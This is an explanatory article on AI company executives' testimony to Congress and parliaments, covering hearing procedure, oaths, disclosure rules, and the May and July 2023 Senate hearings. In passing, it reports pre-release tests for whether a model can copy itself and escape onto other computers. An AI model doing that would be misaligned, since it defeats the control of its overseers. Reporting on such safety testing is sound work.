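# Testimony by frontier AI companies to Congress and parliaments, 2023–2025

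## How legislative hearings work and why AI companies are called

Between 2023 and 2025, leaders and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and other artificial intelligence (AI) companies gave evidence to committees of the US Congress, the UK Parliament and other national legislatures. After OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, legislators wanted to know what such systems could do, what harm they might cause and what the law should require of their developers. Much of the discussion concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what current systems can do.

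A company witness, meaning someone who gives evidence to a legislature while working for or leading an AI company, can describe systems that few outsiders have been able to inspect, but the witness's firm has money at stake in the rules. How legislators can deal with this conflict of interest depends partly on procedure, which differs between Washington and London and, in some relevant ways, between the House and the Senate.

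### A hearing in the US Congress

Witnesses need an invitation to testify to a congressional committee. *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes how the Senate chooses them. Committee staff identify candidates and often interview them, and the chair sends a formal letter. Committees generally try to hear a range of views, but they may invite only people who share the same view. In both the Senate and the House, the minority party has the right to call its own witnesses for at least one day. Senators rarely invoke this right formally, because the parties usually agree on the witness list. Most people accept an invitation because they see a chance to publicise their views, but a committee can subpoena someone who refuses.

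The witness then writes a statement. Senate rules generally require witnesses to submit it at least a day before the hearing, and many committees want it earlier. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* guide to testimony (2026), committees seldom limit the length of the written statement, and the witness usually delivers only a short summary aloud. Senators then ask questions, which staff often draft. They typically alternate between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees go by order of arrival.

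Several Senate committees give each senator five minutes to question each witness in the first round. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) explains that in all House committees, each member who wants to ask questions gets five minutes, although a committee can vote to give selected members or its staff up to an hour. Five minutes suits a prepared question better than a technical cross-examination, and long answers count against the questioner's time.

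After a hearing, legislators can send witnesses written questions, known as questions for the record, to cover some of what they did not have time for. The answers are printed in the official record. The contents page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), the record of a hearing held on 16 May 2023, lists written questions from four senators to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, along with his replies. It also lists letters from people and groups who did not testify, including the AI company Stability AI. One attachment, a report from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, takes up more than 1,200 pages.

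That record has a 2024 publication date, which is not unusual. Senate committees must post a recording or transcript of an open hearing within 21 business days, but the printed volume comes out much later. *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), a dataset of questions and answers from congressional hearings, reports a delay of between two months and two years. A company's written answers may therefore reach the public well after the debate has moved on.

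### Oaths and false statements

Before Altman and the other witnesses spoke in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, asked them to stand and swear an oath, which he described as the Judiciary Committee's custom. According to the Congressional Research Service, most Senate committees rarely require oaths at hearings on legislation and use them mainly for investigations and confirmations. Any senator may administer an oath, while in the House only the committee chair or a member chosen by the chair may do so.

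The oath changes the legal position of a witness who lies, though perhaps less than the ceremony suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *False Statements and Perjury* (2024) explains that perjury carries up to five years in prison and requires proof that the witness wilfully said something under oath that he or she did not believe. The statement must also have been material, meaning capable of influencing the body that heard it, and a single accuser's word is not enough without corroboration. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bronston v. United States* that an answer that is literally true but misleading is not perjury.

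A separate statute on false statements carries the same basic five-year maximum as perjury and doesn't require an oath. It applies more narrowly to Congress, covering only administrative matters, such as procurement, and investigations or reviews that a committee or other congressional body conducts under its authority. Whether a hearing to collect ideas for a future bill counts as a "review" is debatable, so an unsworn company witness at such a hearing may face less legal risk than a sworn one. Courts have convicted corporations of false statements but rarely, if ever, of perjury, so the oath adds legal risk more for the executive who testifies than for the company.

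Both offences apply much more easily to statements of fact than to forecasts and promises, which company witnesses often make. If an executive tells a committee that models will have some dangerous ability by a certain year, and they do not, a prosecutor would still have to show that the executive never believed the forecast.

### An inquiry by a UK select committee

A select committee is a parliamentary committee that takes evidence and publishes reports, to which the government responds. A US hearing can stand alone, but a British session is normally one stage of an inquiry that runs for months. According to the House of Commons (2022) guidance for witnesses, the committee usually picks a topic and then publishes a call for evidence with a list of questions, which anyone may answer. The committee publishes the replies, called written evidence, with its record, and often chooses its oral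 witnesses from the people who sent them. An organisation usually decides whom to send, although the committee may ask for a particular person.

Because of this openness, a company can put its full case on the parliamentary record without answering any questions about it.

The oral session usually lasts up to two hours, and Commons committees prefer to start with questions and skip opening statements. Commons staff tell witnesses informally which topics to expect. The House of Lords (2018) tells its witnesses that they will get a list of likely questions in the week before the session, though members may not stick to it. A transcript goes online soon after the session. Witnesses before the Lords can make minor corrections to the first version, while the Commons keeps the original words and adds corrections in a footnote or a separate document.

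The committee then normally publishes a report with recommendations. These are not binding, but the committee can expect a formal government reply within two months. A congressional hearing creates no comparable duty. The UK Parliament's *Large language models* page shows one such inquiry from start to finish. The Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords closed its call for evidence on 5 September 2023, questioned Google DeepMind and the German company Aleph Alpha on 21 November, and heard from a minister a week later. The government responded to the committee's report, and the committee's chair and the department exchanged letters until at least October 2024.

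British committees have strong powers that they hardly use. Almost all can order people to attend and to hand over papers. The Parliamentary Witnesses Oaths Act 1871 allows any Commons committee to administer an oath, and false evidence under oath can bring up to seven years in prison under the Perjury Act 1911 (New Statesman, 2022). The same article called such oaths rare. Parliamentary privilege complicates any prosecution, because a court case against a witness generally cannot be based on evidence given to a committee. Horne (2015), in *Evidence under oath, perjury and parliamentary privilege*, thought that lawyers may have overstated this obstacle. He cited a standard work on parliamentary procedure which suggests that the 1911 Act implicitly amended the Bill of Rights, the source of the privilege. However, the two perjury cases that Horne took from the Commons Journal both predate the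 1871 Act.

An ordinary, unsworn witness who knowingly misleads a committee commits a contempt of the House, which the Committee of Privileges may investigate. For a foreign executive speaking by video link, damage to the company's reputation is probably the more practical deterrent.

### What witnesses must disclose

Only the House of Representatives has a general disclosure rule for outside witnesses. According to the Congressional Research Service, its "Truth in Testimony" rule requires witnesses from outside government to file a curriculum vitae with their written statement. They must also list any federal grants and contracts, and any payments from foreign governments, that relate to the subject of the hearing and that they or their organisation received in the past 36 months. The rule also covers positions such as director, officer or adviser in any organisation with an interest in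 the subject, so an AI executive must disclose their role at their own company.

The rule does not require witnesses to disclose what shares they own, what their company spends on lobbying, which private investors back it or how a proposed law would affect its revenue. It also has gaps in what it does cover. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, checked the forms of witnesses before three House committees and concluded in *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?* that the rule did not reveal every potential foreign conflict of interest at think tanks.

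The Senate's standing rules have no equivalent, although a committee may set its own requirements. The most prominent AI hearings took place in the Senate.

Parliament asks witnesses to disclose even less. The Commons guidance contains no request for witnesses to declare interests, and the section on interests in the Lords guide covers only those of members. Someone in the Lords asked whether witnesses would have to declare money from countries that the government regards as a threat. The written answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, was that they would not, and that committee members were best placed to spot such cases and raise them. Individual committees can ask for more. The Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Select Committee on Science and Technology Twelfth Report*, from the 2006–07 session, includes a request that oral witnesses declare relevant professional interests,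 which the committee described as simply a matter of information.

A company witness's job title makes their main interest clear, so the lack of a disclosure form may not matter much. It matters more for the academics and think-tank staff on the same panel. If some of them have funding from AI firms, legislators may mistake them for an independent check on the company's account.

### Why legislators turn to the companies

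Members of Congress write laws on climate, health, defence and many other subjects without being experts in them. In *How Congress Gathers Information*, the political scientists Ban, Park and You (2025) start from the premise that legislators have to get their knowledge from outside, and that hearings are one of the main ways they do so. Knowledge about AI is unusually concentrated in the companies that build it. They hold the models, the results of most tests on them and the records of how they were trained, and they employ many of the people who understand the technology best. A university researcher can study a commercial model through the same interface as any customer, but cannot see an unreleased one or learn what an internal test found unless the company allows it.

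Congress also has less in-house expertise than it once had. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, whose staff studied new technologies and reported to both parties, and in 1995 it closed the office by ending its funding. The Congressional Research Service still answers members' questions, but it has no models to test. With an office like the OTA, Congress would still have needed AI companies' cooperation, but it would have had its own staff to check what company witnesses said.

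When legislators invite witnesses, they are partly choosing which arguments to hear, as well as seeking information. For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 committee hearings and 755,540 witnesses between 1960 and 2018. According to Mclaren's summary in *Who Do Members of Congress Receive Information from When Making Policies?*, partisan incentives influence where members look for information more than any other factor. In their later book, *Hearings on the Hill*, Ban, Park and You argue that partisanship and close competition for control of government shape what information legislators collect.

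Committees also consider publicity when they choose witnesses. The Congressional Research Service says they may place celebrity witnesses in the running order to attract media coverage. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024), another collection of hearing transcripts, says television and the internet have turned hearings into political theatre, with members speaking to a remote audience as much as to the room. The chief executive of a famous company is well suited to attracting that attention, and gains a national platform in return.

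Some questions make a point rather than request information. Rudra and colleagues give the example of a member who accuses an agency by asking whether it isn't true that it failed to act. They trained software on transcripts of 16,130 hearings to guess a questioner's party from the wording of the question alone. It was right 59% of the time, modestly better than always guessing the larger party, though accuracy passed 70% in some committees and was close to chance in others. Some of the questioning is therefore partisan performance, but the amount varies by committee, and many questions could have come from either party.

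### Terms and appearances

Some terms recur throughout the testimony. Licensing requires a developer to get government permission, which can be withdrawn, to build or release certain models, much as a drug maker needs approval for a new medicine. Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to control. For example, large developers might persuade an agency to demand tests so expensive that no start-up could afford them. Federal preemption occurs when federal law overrides US state laws. If Congress reserved AI safety rules to the national government, California could no longer enforce its own.

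The table gives the main appearances in order of date and names only the company witnesses. OpenAI's entry for December 2023 is written evidence.

| Date | Body | Witness | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | UK House of Commons, Science and Technology Committee | Hugh Milward; Jen Gennai | Microsoft; Google | Governance of AI |
| 16 May 2023 | US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Sam Altman; Christina Montgomery | OpenAI; IBM | Rules for AI |
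| 25 July 2023 | Same subcommittee | Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Principles for regulation |
| 12 September 2023 | Same subcommittee | Brad Smith; William Dally | Microsoft; NVIDIA | Legislation on AI |
| 19 September 2023 | US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence | Yann LeCun | Meta | AI and national security |
| 21 November 2023 | UK House of Lords, Communications and Digital Committee | Company representatives | Google DeepMind; Aleph Alpha | Large language models |
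| December 2023 | Same Lords committee | Written evidence | OpenAI | Large language models and copyright |
| February 2024 | Canadian House of Commons, Standing Committee on Industry and Technology | Company representatives | Amazon; Google; Meta; Microsoft | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act |
| August–September 2024 | Australian Senate, Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence | Company representatives | Amazon; Google; Meta | Adoption and regulation of AI |
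| 8 May 2025 | US Senate Commerce Committee | Sam Altman; Brad Smith | OpenAI; Microsoft | US competitiveness in AI |
| 25 June 2025 | US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark | Anthropic | AI competition with China |
| 17 December 2025 | US House Homeland Security subcommittees | Logan Graham | Anthropic | AI and cybersecurity |

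## May 2023: OpenAI and IBM before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee

On 16 May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held a hearing on rules for AI. Its chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a recording that imitated his voice. ChatGPT had written the words, and software trained on his speeches had produced the voice. Blumenthal said that Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI before the threats became real. Most of the senators who spoke after him also cited social media as a warning.

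Three witnesses testified for almost three hours, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. Sam Altman led OpenAI, which had released its newest model, GPT-4, in March. Christina Montgomery was chief privacy and trust officer at IBM, which sells AI systems to businesses. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, had founded AI companies and was well known for criticising the technology behind ChatGPT. All three wanted Congress to regulate AI, but they disagreed about how to decide which systems to regulate. Altman emphasised a system's capabilities, Montgomery its uses, and Marcus the number of people it reaches.

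### Altman's three-part proposal

In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a "crucial threshold of capabilities". He also wrote that developers should test their models before release, with outside help, and publish the results.

He gave a more concrete version to John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI, that they might rush to regulate it anyway, and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use it to kill everyone. He then asked each witness to name two or three rules they would make if they were in charge for a day.

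Altman said he would start by setting up a new agency. Anyone building AI beyond a set level of capability would need a licence from it, which it could later revoke. He would also create safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release. One such test, which he said OpenAI had used, is whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. Finally, he would require independent audits, in which experts from outside both the company and the agency check whether a model meets the standards.

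These parts depend on each other. The licence would give the agency power over developers, the test results would show when to use that power, and the audits would mean the agency didn't have to rely on developers' own accounts. The scheme would be only as strong as its threshold and tests, and Altman was vague about both.

Jon Ossoff, a Democrat from Georgia, asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman said the easiest measure would be compute, the amount of calculation that goes into a model, although regulators would have to adjust the threshold as developers found more efficient methods. He preferred a threshold based on abilities. When Ossoff pressed for examples, he named models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and models that could help create new biological agents. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts but can't be sure of its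 abilities until the model is tested. A threshold based on abilities is therefore easier to apply to a model's release than to its development, and Altman wanted licences for both.

Kennedy followed up in writing, asking for a list of the tests OpenAI used for dangerous capabilities and for the specific tests a model had to pass before release. In his replies, *Questions for the Record* (2023), Altman answered the first question by enclosing the GPT-4 System Card, OpenAI's published account of that model's risks and its tests for them. He answered the second by describing a process in which a safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones, while small updates went through fewer tests. He said OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as a refusal rate for a category of risk, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged"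 to a reasonably stable point.

Altman was therefore recommending pass-or-fail testing that OpenAI did not consistently apply to itself. The proposal could still have been sincere, since a lack of settled standards is a good reason for a regulator to write some. But a senator drafting a bill would have found few tests to include.

Altman's spoken and written testimony also differed on audits. He told the senators that before releasing any new system OpenAI engaged outside experts for "detailed reviews and independent audits", but in his written statement he said only that it engaged them for feedback. His main written example was a preliminary evaluation by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, of whether GPT-4 could carry out certain actions autonomously. This was a useful check on one risk, but much narrower than the audits he proposed to Kennedy.

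Altman's written answer to Kennedy about legislation, given just over five weeks after the hearing, was also weaker than his oral one. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of the most capable models, and suggested that licensees might have to assess risks before release and adopt strong security. He did not mention a new agency, the power to revoke a licence or independent audits. He also saw a role for voluntary commitments by companies before new laws took effect. By May 2025 he was warning senators against requiring government approval before a model's release.

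### Licences for future models only

Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked what kind of licensing scheme could cover such a broad technology. She was thinking of existing harms, such as a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest that had spread widely online. Altman replied that the law could require labels on generated images, and he agreed when Hirono pointed out that this didn't need a licensing scheme. He told her that licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today". He wanted it for systems closer to artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He was not sure how long that would take.

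With this qualification, Altman was not proposing that OpenAI should need a licence for GPT-4 or ChatGPT. He had not mentioned the qualification earlier, when Lindsey Graham, a Republican from South Carolina, asked whether "these tools you're creating" should be licensed and Altman said yes.

There are reasonable arguments for this position. Licensing every existing chatbot would burden small developers and academic researchers for a modest gain in safety, and Congress would need time to set up an agency before more dangerous models arrived. Altman told the senators several times that the rules should apply to OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and leave room for start-ups and open-source projects.

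The licensing proposal would have placed little burden on OpenAI at first, while the company got immediate credit for asking to be regulated. A threshold that exempts small firms stops exempting them when they start to catch up, so a newcomer would then need a licence to compete with companies that had built their position before licences existed. Altman acknowledged in his written answers that it was still an open question how to avoid unnecessary burdens on smaller firms.

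### An international body

Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said that a US agency could not control AI coming from abroad. Marcus had already suggested a neutral international organisation for AI safety research, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and had argued in *The Economist* for an international agency. Altman agreed that the US should lead but said something global was necessary. He cited the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons.

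He admitted that the idea sounded naive, but he thought it could work because advanced models need many specialised chips, which are in limited supply, and the US has power over the companies involved. He thought the US could therefore set standards that other countries would have to adopt.

Graham objected that no such arrangement would work without China. Altman then softened his position a little, saying that it need not be a world organisation as long as some set of controls had global effect. None of the senators asked what the inspectors would inspect. The IAEA can measure and seal nuclear material, but a finished AI model is a file that someone can copy. Altman's point about chips was therefore probably the more practical part of the analogy.

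### IBM's case for regulating uses

In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), Montgomery argued that Congress should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. She compared AI to a wrench, which can help someone assemble a desk or an aeroplane. The safety rules for desks and aeroplanes are very different, and neither set deals mainly with the tools used to assemble them.

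IBM calls this approach "precision regulation". A chatbot that recommends restaurants would face light rules, while a system that helps decide who gets credit, housing or a job would face strict ones. Companies would have to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. For high-risk uses they would also have to test for bias and other effects on the public, and attest that they had done so. Montgomery focused mostly on regulating uses, but she also wanted developers to disclose technical information about their models and training data.

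IBM's Christina Montgomery opposed a new AI agency. She said existing regulators already had authority over their own fields and Congress should not slow down action on current risks. Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and Montgomery agreed.

Hirono raised the more basic problem that the same chatbot can write a joke or produce material for election fraud, so the developer cannot know in advance which category of use applies. Rules about uses work well for a system with one job, such as scoring loan applications, but less well for a general-purpose model whose users decide what to do with it. Montgomery argued in writing that rules tied to risk can cover any application, even unforeseen ones. But regulators would still have to notice a new use before classifying it as high-risk, and some harm might happen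 first.

IBM's proposal also suited its business. IBM sold AI to other companies, and Montgomery wanted the rules to target whoever deploys a system that interacts with the public, so much of the burden would have fallen on IBM's customers.

In her written replies, *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), Montgomery made two requests that were not in her prepared statement. She asked for federal preemption of state laws on similar concerns, and for regulators to enforce the rules "rather than through a private right of action", which would let individuals sue over violations. Less than three weeks earlier, Blumenthal had said that the duty of care she favoured fitted the idea of a private right of action, and she had answered that this was exactly right. She may have meant to endorse only the duty of care, but a senator who relied on the transcript would have misunderstood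 IBM's position on who should be able to sue.

### Marcus's safety review

In response to Kennedy's question, Marcus proposed a safety review before widespread release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines. If a company wants to introduce something to 100 million people, he said, "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". He also wanted a nimble agency that could monitor systems after release and recall them, and he called for public funding of research on trustworthy AI. He told Durbin that the country probably needed a cabinet-level organisation, because there were many risks and the technology was moving quickly.

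In *Replies to Senate Queries*, Marcus (2023) explained how the review might work. Researchers who released a system on a small scale would do little more than register it. A company planning a large release would have to submit a safety case, an argument that the system is safe enough to use. Outside experts would examine the safety case and could ask for more data or safeguards. In his oral testimony, Marcus had asked for independent scientists to get access to models before release, so that the companies were not the only source of evidence.

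Marcus's approach depended on the size of the release, so unlike Altman's, it would have covered products already on the market. But it could miss a model capable of helping someone make a biological weapon, which would be dangerous with a thousand users, or with one if a thief copied it before release. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect, because a clinical trial tests a drug for a particular condition, while people use a chatbot for almost anything. That range of uses was IBM's reason for regulating uses. Marcus told the senators more than once that he was not an expert on how to design agencies.

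| | Altman (OpenAI) | Montgomery (IBM) | Marcus (academic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What brings a system under the strictest rules | Abilities above a threshold | A high-risk use, such as decisions on credit or jobs | Release to a very large number of people |
| New US agency | Yes, with power to grant and revoke licences | No, build on existing regulators | Yes, at cabinet level |
| Main check | Set tests, confirmed by independent audits | Impact assessments by companies | A safety case that outside experts review |
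| Liability for harm | New framework, with responsibility shared among developers, businesses and users | Existing law | New framework that includes indirect harm |

### Doubts about an agency

Peter Welch, a Democrat from Vermont, supported a new agency but asked what could go wrong with one. Altman said it could slow American companies down while China advanced, and its rules could be too heavy for small firms. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture. He said the government might appear to act while achieving little, and the burden of compliance would keep small companies out.

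Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, thought that regulatory agencies are usually captured by the industries they regulate. He proposed instead a federal right of action that would let anyone harmed by generative AI sue. Altman seemed puzzled and asked whether people could already sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that existing law has gaps, for instance on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

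Blumenthal, a former federal prosecutor and Connecticut attorney general, said that Congress could create ten new agencies, but the companies would "run circles around them" unless the agencies had money and scientists of their own. This is a serious objection to licensing, because an agency that cannot judge a model's safety for itself will tend to accept the developer's judgment. Tech Policy Press reported that by September he was seeking a legislative framework with basic safeguards for AI products.

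Hawley also asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but he told Hawley he was mainly concerned about large-scale release without a safety case. Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. He preferred audits and safety standards to a pause of fixed length. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical, and Blumenthal and the New Jersey Democrat Cory Booker thought the rest of the world would not stop.

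### How the senators received Altman

Durbin called the hearing historic and said he could not recall when representatives of large companies had come before senators to "plead with us to regulate them". The tech news site TechCrunch said the senators focused on Altman because his company was powerful and because, unlike most chief executives, he was not begging Congress to leave his industry alone. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2023) opened with Altman's statement that government intervention would be critical.

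Companies' requests for regulation were less novel than Durbin suggested. Coons mentioned at the same hearing that companies had been asking Congress for a data privacy law, which it had failed to pass. A request for regulation also means little until it is clear which regulation the company wants. Blumenthal made this point at the end, when he described industries that favour rules in general and then oppose every specific one. But he exempted the witnesses, whose willingness he thought was "genuine and authentic".

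Graham mostly asked Altman leading questions. He pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence and asked whether AI tools should be licensed too, and Altman said yes. Graham then asked whether the simplest and most effective approach was an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress", and Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about that. Altman also agreed that the agency should be able to revoke licences. His answers put useful commitments on the record, but Graham did not ask which models would need a licence or what a developer would have to prove to get one.

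He was much harder on Montgomery, interrupting her repeatedly as she tried to explain that some tools might need a licence but that existing regulators could handle many of the issues. He said he did not understand how anyone could think that such a transformative technology needed no agency. When Booker later asked whether she could imagine the need for a specialised agency, she said "absolutely", but then talked mostly about giving the government the right skills and resources.

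After hearing the three-part proposal, Kennedy asked Altman whether he would be qualified to administer the rules. Altman said that he loved his current job, and when Kennedy asked whether anyone else was qualified, he offered to send recommendations. Kennedy was probably half joking, but he had invited the head of a leading AI company to run its regulator, or to suggest who should, and no one remarked on it. Hawley made his argument about captured agencies later in the hearing.

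Graham gave Altman a minute to discuss AI in warfare, and Ossoff asked him what a national privacy law should contain. Altman told both senators that their subjects were far outside his expertise. Ossoff said he would still like to hear his opinion.

Marcus challenged Altman more directly than most of the senators did. In his opening statement, he said the big technology companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us", and asked why anyone should. He quoted OpenAI's original aim of benefiting humanity without a need to generate financial return, and said that seven years later the company was largely beholden to Microsoft. Altman, by contrast, wrote in his statement that Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no seat on the board and did not control OpenAI, and that a nonprofit governed the whole organisation.

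Blumenthal quoted Altman's view that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus later pointed out that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never said what was. Altman then said that the industry could cause "significant harm to the world", but he didn't describe how, and Blumenthal did not ask.

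But Marcus also helped Altman's standing near the end of the hearing, when he told the senators that he was sitting next to Altman and that Altman's sincerity about the risks was obvious in person. Booker said he believed in Altman's values, which he knew from their conversations, and Blumenthal also referred to private talks. Some senators had therefore formed a view of Altman before he testified, in meetings with no public transcript.

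Even if Altman was sincere, his sincerity did not answer Marcus's opening point about money and companies drifting from their missions. A sincere chief executive can still face pressure from investors or lose the job.

Some exchanges were less friendly. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, said that her staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about queues at a polling station, and that the draft sent voters to an invented address. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Altman to commit not to train models on musicians' copyrighted work without their consent. He said that creators deserved control over how others use their creations, but made no such commitment. A month later, in a written reply to Thom Tillis of North Carolina, he took a firmer position in OpenAI's favour, saying he did not believe that public policy should restrict "anyone's ability to learn from a work".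 In the context of the question, "anyone" included the developers of AI models.

The tech news site GeekWire reported that the subcommittee seemed to receive Altman's remarks favourably. Legislators could also hold him to what he said. In a later letter to him, Warren and Trahan, two Democratic members of Congress, quoted his testimony that companies must test models internally and externally and publish the results.

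### Altman's stake in OpenAI

Kennedy asked Altman whether he could run the agency, and then whether he made a lot of money. Altman replied that he was paid enough for health insurance and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." Kennedy was surprised and told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. Altman said he did the work because he loved it. The exchange made him appear to lack the usual financial motive, and nobody followed up on it.

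Altman's Senate answer about his financial interest in OpenAI came up again in May 2026, when he testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early backer of OpenAI, had filed against the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman confirmed that he held an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator he ran from 2014 to 2019. He has repeatedly said that he has no direct stake. The Mendocino Voice reported that Musk's lawyer challenged the truthfulness of the Senate answer because Altman had not disclosed the indirect interest. Altman's lawyers then filed a brief accusing Musk's lawyer of "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" during the questioning, according to Tech Brew.

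If "equity in OpenAI" means shares that Altman owned himself, his answer was accurate, and the *Bronston* ruling on literally true answers would make a perjury prosecution difficult. But the senators had good reason to understand him as saying that he had no financial stake in the company's success, which was not the whole truth. How much the omission matters depends largely on the size of his indirect interest. A small share of a fund's investment would create a far weaker motive than a typical founder's stake. The senators had no disclosure form to check, so they would have had to ask him about indirect interests.

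Altman's financial position still attracted interest in late 2026. Dina (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* that he had told *Vanity Fair* why he had no equity.

### Advertising

Hawley worried that AI trained on personal data could become extraordinarily good at capturing people's attention. Altman replied that OpenAI had no advertising business and was not building user profiles or trying to make people use ChatGPT more. He said the company was so short of computer chips that it would prefer people to use ChatGPT less. He gave Ossoff much the same answer about children's safety. He told Durbin in writing, "We do not sell ads, build user profiles, or attempt to maximize" the time people spend with OpenAI's products.

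Booker was the only senator to ask whether OpenAI would ever turn to advertising. Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never", but said he preferred subscriptions. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would start testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some users in the United States.

Altman therefore described OpenAI's 2023 business accurately to the committee, and his answer to Booker left room for the change. But he had also given the absence of advertising as his main reason for thinking that ChatGPT would avoid the incentives that had made social media harmful, and those incentives especially worried the senators. OpenAI's business model was a weak safeguard because the company could change it, and the committee did not ask for a commitment to keep it.

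### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects online services from liability for content that others provide. If a user posts a defamatory message on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually not the network. Graham compared the network to the owner of a billboard that displays someone else's slander. Several senators blamed this protection for the harms of social media and wanted to know whether AI companies would claim it too.

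The legal question under Section 230 is whether a chatbot's answer counts as content from someone else. Marcus told Graham that reproducing content is fundamentally different from generating it. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which suggests that Section 230 should not protect its developer. But it does so in response to a user's request and draws on text that other people wrote. Hawley told Altman that OpenAI did not have Section 230 protection. Marcus replied that, as far as he knew, the matter was unsettled.

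Graham asked Altman whether OpenAI was claiming that the law applied to its tool. Altman said he did not think the law was even the right framework and that the country needed "a totally new approach". Graham asked again whether the company claimed any such legal protection, and Altman said, "No, I don't think we're saying anything like that." Graham also asked whether a person harmed by the tool could sue OpenAI under existing law. Altman first said this was beyond his legal expertise, and then said companies needed to have clear responsibility.

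Montgomery was more definite in her written answers, saying that IBM did not believe Section 230 should extend to AI and thought ordinary common law could deal with most questions of liability. Altman wrote that a new framework should divide responsibility among AI services, the businesses that build on them and users, according to the choices each controls. He also asked legislators to recognise that AI systems "respond to human-driven commands". Unlike Section 230 immunity, this approach would leave developers liable for their own choices, but it would still move part of the responsibility for a chatbot's output onto the person who asked for it.

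Altman told Graham what OpenAI was claiming in May 2023, but he did not promise that its lawyers would never raise a Section 230 defence. Only Congress or the courts could settle whether that defence was available. Hawley told Marcus that Congress could easily exclude generative AI from Section 230, and the following month he and Blumenthal introduced a bill to do so, which did not become law.

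## July 2023: Anthropic's forecast and proposals to the same subcommittee

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, testified to the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman. He had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is one of OpenAI's main rivals. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Amodei appeared with two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

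Four days earlier, the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies, including Anthropic. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Blumenthal welcomed the commitments but called them unspecific and unenforceable. He said he had concluded the country needed some kind of regulatory agency, and he wanted to use the hearing to write enforceable laws. Amodei named a particular danger and gave a date for it, whereas Altman had avoided describing his worst fear in May.

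### The arithmetic of progress

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) told the senators that the most important thing to understand about AI was how fast it was moving. He proposed a rough measure of an AI system's power, which multiplies the number of chips used to train it by their speed and by the effectiveness of the training algorithms. He estimated that the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year.

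He did not calculate the combined growth rate. If chip speed doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about 1.4 (the square root of 2) each year. The combined rate is therefore between about 6 times a year (2 × 1.4 × 2) and 20 times a year (5 × 2 × 2).

| Growth factor | Slowest | Fastest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | 2 | 5 |
| Chip speed, per year | 1.4 | 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | 2 | 2 |
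| Combined, per year | about 6 | 20 |
| Combined, after two years | 32 | 400 |
| Combined, after three years | about 180 | 8,000 |

Even the slow rate is very fast compared with most technologies. But the range matters for predicting dates, because an increase that takes two years at the fast rate takes about three and a half at the slow one.

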